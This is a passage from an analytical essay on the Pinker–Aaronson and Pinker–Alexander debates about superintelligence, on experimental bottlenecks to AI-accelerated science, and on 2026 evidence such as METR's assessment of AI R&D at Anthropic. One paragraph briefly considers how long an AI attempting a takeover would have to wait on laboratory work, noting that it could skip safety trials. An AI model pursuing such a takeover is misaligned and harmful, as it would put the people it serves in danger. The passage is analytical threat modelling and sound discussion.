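Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, made the most detailed attempt to estimate the delay caused by slow experiments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how quickly it could cure diseases. He accepts nearly everything Pinker says about experiments. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people often take years. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, which gains little from adding more of them once it has run out of planes.

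Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI could pack the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of the progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than lucky experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks that researchers could pursue many such discoveries at once, because most do not depend on one another.

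Under the formula, biology can go ten times faster only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than about a tenth of the time that research takes now. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, which would require waiting to take up less than a hundredth of that time. One tenth seems optimistic when experiments run for weeks, months and years, but he expects AI to reduce the waiting through better animal and cell models and trials that need fewer attempts.

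Amodei's evidence from late discoveries is weaker than it looks. CRISPR is an obvious missed opportunity now that we know it works, but bacteria have many other curious features that might have seemed just as promising, and biologists may have had no way to pick out the right one without laboratory experiments. Amodei also has a financial interest in AI. Still, he agrees with Pinker that experiments limit how fast research can go, and he puts that limit at ten times the present speed or more, which would be enough to transform medicine.

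### The evidence from 2026

Aaronson ended his side of the debate by predicting a "huge uncontrolled experiment" in which problem-solving ability would grow enormously while everything else stayed much the same. He wondered whether the machines would "churn uselessly" for lack of material from the physical world. Some results are now available, and they differ greatly by field.

AI has made major advances in mathematics, which needs almost no physical data. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, a question open for about 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and a computer has checked it in the programming language Lean. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000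 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported that the search took 88 hours and the formal verification another 17. The agents' combined running time was about a century.

The proof counters Pinker's point about exponential search. There are also exponentially many possible proofs, so 10,000 agents guessing blindly would have found nothing. The system evidently had good shortcuts, as Aaronson assumed his Einstein would. Pinker also said in 2022 that AI was not even heading towards an Einstein, which now seems wrong. The proof does not affect his point about experiments, because it concerns a set of equations, and learning how well they describe real water still requires measurements.

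AI research lies in between. Researchers don't need a wet laboratory, but they do need chips to test their ideas by training models. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that automated researchers would use the same scarce computing power as their experiments. A company might therefore gain nothing from running them until their ideas were better than those of its best staff.

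METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of what happens in practice. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, unusually deep access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing the research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

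Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The formula is a reason for caution about that extrapolation. If waiting is 20 percent of the work in a field, the field can never go more than five times faster. When AI makes the thinking about 2.7 times faster, the field goes twice as fast, and thinking still takes up 60 percent of the remaining time, so the bottleneck would not yet be obvious. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applied similar reasoning to programming at Anthropic. If half of the work is something other than writing code, and the coding can't proceed without it, even instant coding can only double the output. A doubling so far is therefore consistent with either a low limit on the total speedup or a very high one.

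Slow feedback may also limit what AI systems learn to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, but the models did worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Developers train models by trial and error on problems with quick, clear answers. This is harder when success takes months to confirm, as it often does with a new research direction.

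Pinker's argument is strongest for laboratory biology and drug trials. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by the end of the decade, the physical side of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital side. The drug company Insilico Medicine is an early example of why. It reported in 2021 that, with the help of AI, it had gone from choosing a biological target for a lung disease to a candidate drug in under 18 months, a stage that usually takes several years. The results of a 71-patient trial appeared in 2025. Even if the AI had done its part instantly, those results would have come only about a year and a half sooner, in a process that took nearly six years.

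Medical trials may overstate how long an AI attempting a takeover would have to wait, though. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect a small benefit, while a drug with a large effect can get through much faster. Doctors also have to show that a drug is safe, which an AI that wanted to do harm would not need to do. The AI would still need a laboratory, and people or robots to work in it.

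## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can keep rising, 2022 to 2026

Pinker doubts that anything can be better at thinking in general, though estimates of how much AI could speed up research assume that machines can become much better thinkers than people. In the June 2022 exchange on Aaronson's blog, he defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He argued that someone has to build the goal in and that no physical system can foresee everything its environment will do. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will only produce "better and better gadgets".

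The definition is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Pinker pointed out that a basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. That is true of strategies, but a good coach who moves from a college team to a professional one uses the same intelligence to learn the new rules and change the strategy.

Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever outlined a model of what general intelligence would consist of. In fact Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had published one in 2007. It uses much the same ingredients as Pinker's definition:

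Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system and Υ is its overall score. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the system's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each environment has its own goal. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

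Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method finds the shortest program. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. But the formula shows that a system can have a single level of intelligence, in Pinker's sense of the word, across infinitely many environments. It also partly supports Pinker, because the weights add up to no more than 1, so intelligence on this definition has an upper limit.

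Some of Pinker's supporters appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. When a reader raised this idea, Aaronson replied in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (July 2022) that almost nobody cares how an algorithm performs in a random environment. The physical and social worlds are full of patterns, and brains would be useless if they were not. Pinker's inference would hold in a world where learning one thing never helped with another.

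Russell had argued in the 2020 podcast that AI could become general without anyone placing all minds on a single scale. A Go program is given the whole board and the rules, and it chooses from a fixed list of moves. Researchers can relax such assumptions one at a time, and each time the methods apply to a bit more of the real world. DeepMind's MuZero learned Go, chess and dozens of video games without being given the rules. But the first programs to beat professionals at poker, where players hide their cards, used quite different methods from the Go programs, and today's most general systems grew out of programs that predict text. Russell seems to have been right that generality was coming, though much of it came from other methods.

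### The general factor and Superman

Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, pointed out that Pinker's long-standing defense of *g*, the general factor of intelligence, was awkward for his position. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor behind that tendency. It also correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness. Constantin asked whether it was so unreasonable to extend *g* well past the human maximum, though not to infinity.

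Pinker answered that *g* measures differences among people within a narrow range and explains nothing about how thinking works. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better shooters, but we can't learn anything about how bodies work from the total.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose people take ten tests, and the scores on every pair of tests correlate at 0.3. The strongest single factor then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10, or 37 percent, of the variation in scores. If the scores were uncorrelated, it would account for 10 percent. The calculation uses only the correlations, so it can't show what causes them. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor appears even if the mind consists of many independent abilities, as long as each test draws on a large sample of them and the samples overlap.

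So *g* isn't evidence against Pinker's view of the mind as a collection of gadgets. But that view doesn't show that the total can't rise, since improving most of the gadgets would raise it. In June, Pinker had compared *g* to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how cars move, but engineers have been increasing horsepower for more than a century.

Pinker's better argument came from the history of computing. If superintelligence means very high IQ scores, he wrote, it has been here since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any human. Old programs also beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary tests and analogies, but none of this helped a computer drive a car. Digit memory helps predict a person's other abilities because these abilities happen to be correlated in humans, but they were not correlated in the machines of the 1970s.

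Pinker then compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine a being that flies, has X-ray vision and is nearly invulnerable, and would recognise one on sight. That doesn't mean a physiology called "superpower" exists, or that larger doses of steroids would produce it. Machines do fly and see through things, but they use a different technology for each.

Aaronson replied that Pinker had confused two objections, that superintelligence is incoherent and that it is physically impossible. A perpetual motion machine, unlike a square circle, is a coherent idea, because we would know one if we saw it, but physics rules it out. If Pinker now meant only that superintelligence was physically impossible, he needed a reason from physics or biology. Aaronson suggested a test case, a mind as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was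 beyond the average person. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, be light enough to carry and run on very little energy, and evolution did not shape them for advanced mathematics. It would be a strange coincidence if they were close to the best that physics allows.

Pinker's fallback argument was economic. He thought a machine that surpassed humans at everything might be like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people predicted in the 1960s, which are physically possible but hard to build and of doubtful benefit. He had asked in June who would care whether the best automated driver was also a good babysitter. This argument has held up less well than his philosophical one, because AI companies found that one large model could translate, write software and draft contracts, and that they could sell it to the customers for all those services at once. Aaronson had made a similar point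 about computers, imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who asked why anyone would want one device for letter-writing, music and arithmetic.

### Diminishing returns

Even if intelligence is a quantity, more of it may bring smaller and smaller gains. The commentator Richard Hanania argued this in a 2023 article, which led to an email discussion with Pinker that Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. In noughts and crosses, an extreme example, two careful children will always draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them. One of Aaronson's readers suspected that even Go was like this, because the program AlphaZero mostly chooses the same moves as the best humans. Long-range weather forecasting also shows diminishing returns.

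Go is a poor example for the sceptics, however. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem*, an introduction to the case that AI threatens human extinction, that within a year Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. If AlphaZero's moves are mostly the same as a champion's, the few that differ are enough to win nearly every game.

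Diminishing returns to intelligence are reassuring only if they set in before a machine has a decisive lead. Under the rating system used in chess and Go, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99 percent. The second 400 points add much less than the first, but by then the stronger player already has a decisive lead. Returns may well diminish sooner in politics or war, where luck and missing information matter more than in Go, and where the weaker side can change the rules or refuse to play.

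The physicist David Deutsch, who has also discussed AI with Pinker, proposes a different limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On that view, an AI could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could use computers to make up some of the difference. Deutsch's argument supports Pinker only awkwardly, because it credits every person with the kind of general ability that Pinker calls incoherent. His limit is also not very reassuring, since a person who needed ten thousand years of study to follow an opponent's plan would still lose.

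### Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing. He apologised for any offence but still called most doom scenarios preposterous. In one argument, which Alexander quotes in full, Pinker claims that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

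Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that his argument needed nothing philosophically dubious. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below human level.

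Alexander's argument requires only that intelligence can be ranked, though critics of the word "intelligence" tend to assume it requires more. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, draws on the psychologist Joel Michell to distinguish a ranking from a quantity. Lengths are quantities because they add up, so two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. IQ scores only locate a person within a crowd, and someone who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares this to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. This is a fair objection to graphs that extend a straight line to superintelligence, but it doesn't affect Alexander's argument, because we can still rank diamond above topaz by which scratches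 the other, whatever numbers we give them.

A ranking can still rise forever without passing a given point, as the series ½, ¾, ⅞ never reaches 1. Showing that the models will pass us therefore takes evidence about particular abilities, not just evidence that each model is better than the last. In mathematics that evidence is now very strong. Aaronson observed in July 2022 that language models were learning mathematics in roughly the order students do, from arithmetic to word problems to high-school mathematics, with elite competitions next. He asked why this should happen if there were no such thing as mathematical ability. The models did go on to win the competitions, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

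The order of progress has a simpler explanation than a general mathematical ability. Hard proofs contain many easy steps, so any learner has to master those first. But that doesn't explain why the same models also became better at translation and poetry.

Alexander explains this with something like *g*. He cites studies that find a general factor in rats and in primates, and similar work on birds. The study he cites for birds, by MacLean and colleagues, gave 36 species two tests of self-control, so it could hardly have found a factor common to all mental abilities. He then argues that the AI systems best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those tasks.

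Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 gives only weak evidence for a single underlying ability. Children's shoe size and vocabulary also rise together, because both increase with age. Successive models have had more computing power, more data and better training, any of which could improve many separate gadgets at once. Alexander's argument doesn't need a single underlying ability, though. It requires only that companies can improve most of a model's abilities together by spending more on it, whatever the cause. Pinker could reasonably reply that some abilities, such as skilled manual work, have lagged far behind.

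### Pinker's forecasts

Alexander also accuses Pinker of thinking, at every stage, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander's earliest example, from 2019, is an image with no link to the original, which makes it hard to check. He links to the other two, which are more careful than he suggests.

In June 2022 Pinker asked whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, and answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought that enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. His doubt was reasonable at the time. A month later, one of Aaronson's readers gave GPT-3 a story in which a man called Jörg watches someone put two balls and then three more into a basket, and one ball is then removed behind his back. Asked how many balls Jörg would think were in the basket, GPT-3 answered two instead of five.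 Later models answer such questions easily, so Pinker's doubt was wrong. He had also remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, but within a few years people were using its successors for both.

The 2023 example is less fair to Pinker. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), an interviewer asked him what would happen if chatbots got better, perhaps exponentially. Alexander quotes Pinker as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially" but leaves out the rest of the sentence, "but it will improve", which contradicts the charge that he expected no progress.

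The first half of the sentence, Pinker's forecast that intelligence will not grow exponentially, has still held up badly. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months, which is exponential growth. Hours of work are not units of intelligence, but if intelligence has no units, nobody can say whether it will grow exponentially, and Pinker's forecast had no more basis than the one he was rejecting.

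Pinker's forecasts have held up better than his explanations. ChatGPT told him it could not say whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon. He thought this was because its training text never stated that people live for continuous stretches of time. If so, more training on ordinary text should not have fixed the error, but later models answer correctly. He correctly predicted that models would make fewer blunders but still make some. He also said that machines would probably always exceed humans at some things and not at others. That is still true, though machines have since overtaken people in many fields.

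Pinker has erred in the other direction too. In July 2022 he admitted that he would have expected AI to surpass human drivers years earlier, and said he now thought it was still "years if not decades away". Aaronson replied that the best prototypes already seemed nearly as safe as people, at least in well-mapped cities. Waymo has since reported that its driverless taxis have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Forecasts from both sides tend to look wrong later. In his November 2026 essay, six weeks before 2027 began, Pinker points out that Alexander and his co-authors had given 2027 as the single most likely year for the events of *AI 2027*. He adds that their median dates were somewhat later.

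Alexander's case from successive models is an answer to Pinker's claim about mechanisms, but not to Pinker's claim about observation, the other half of the argument Alexander quoted. Ranking GPT-3, GPT-6 and GPT-9 doesn't show how much any of them could learn without new data.

The successes of the past four years do not seem to have changed Pinker's view of intelligence. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review written in Rand's voice, notes that he still calls intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir in the November essay. According to Robbins, Pinker agrees with Alexander that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, but he thinks an apocalypse is less likely because AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce. Alexander, by contrast, expects people to hand over the power to AI.
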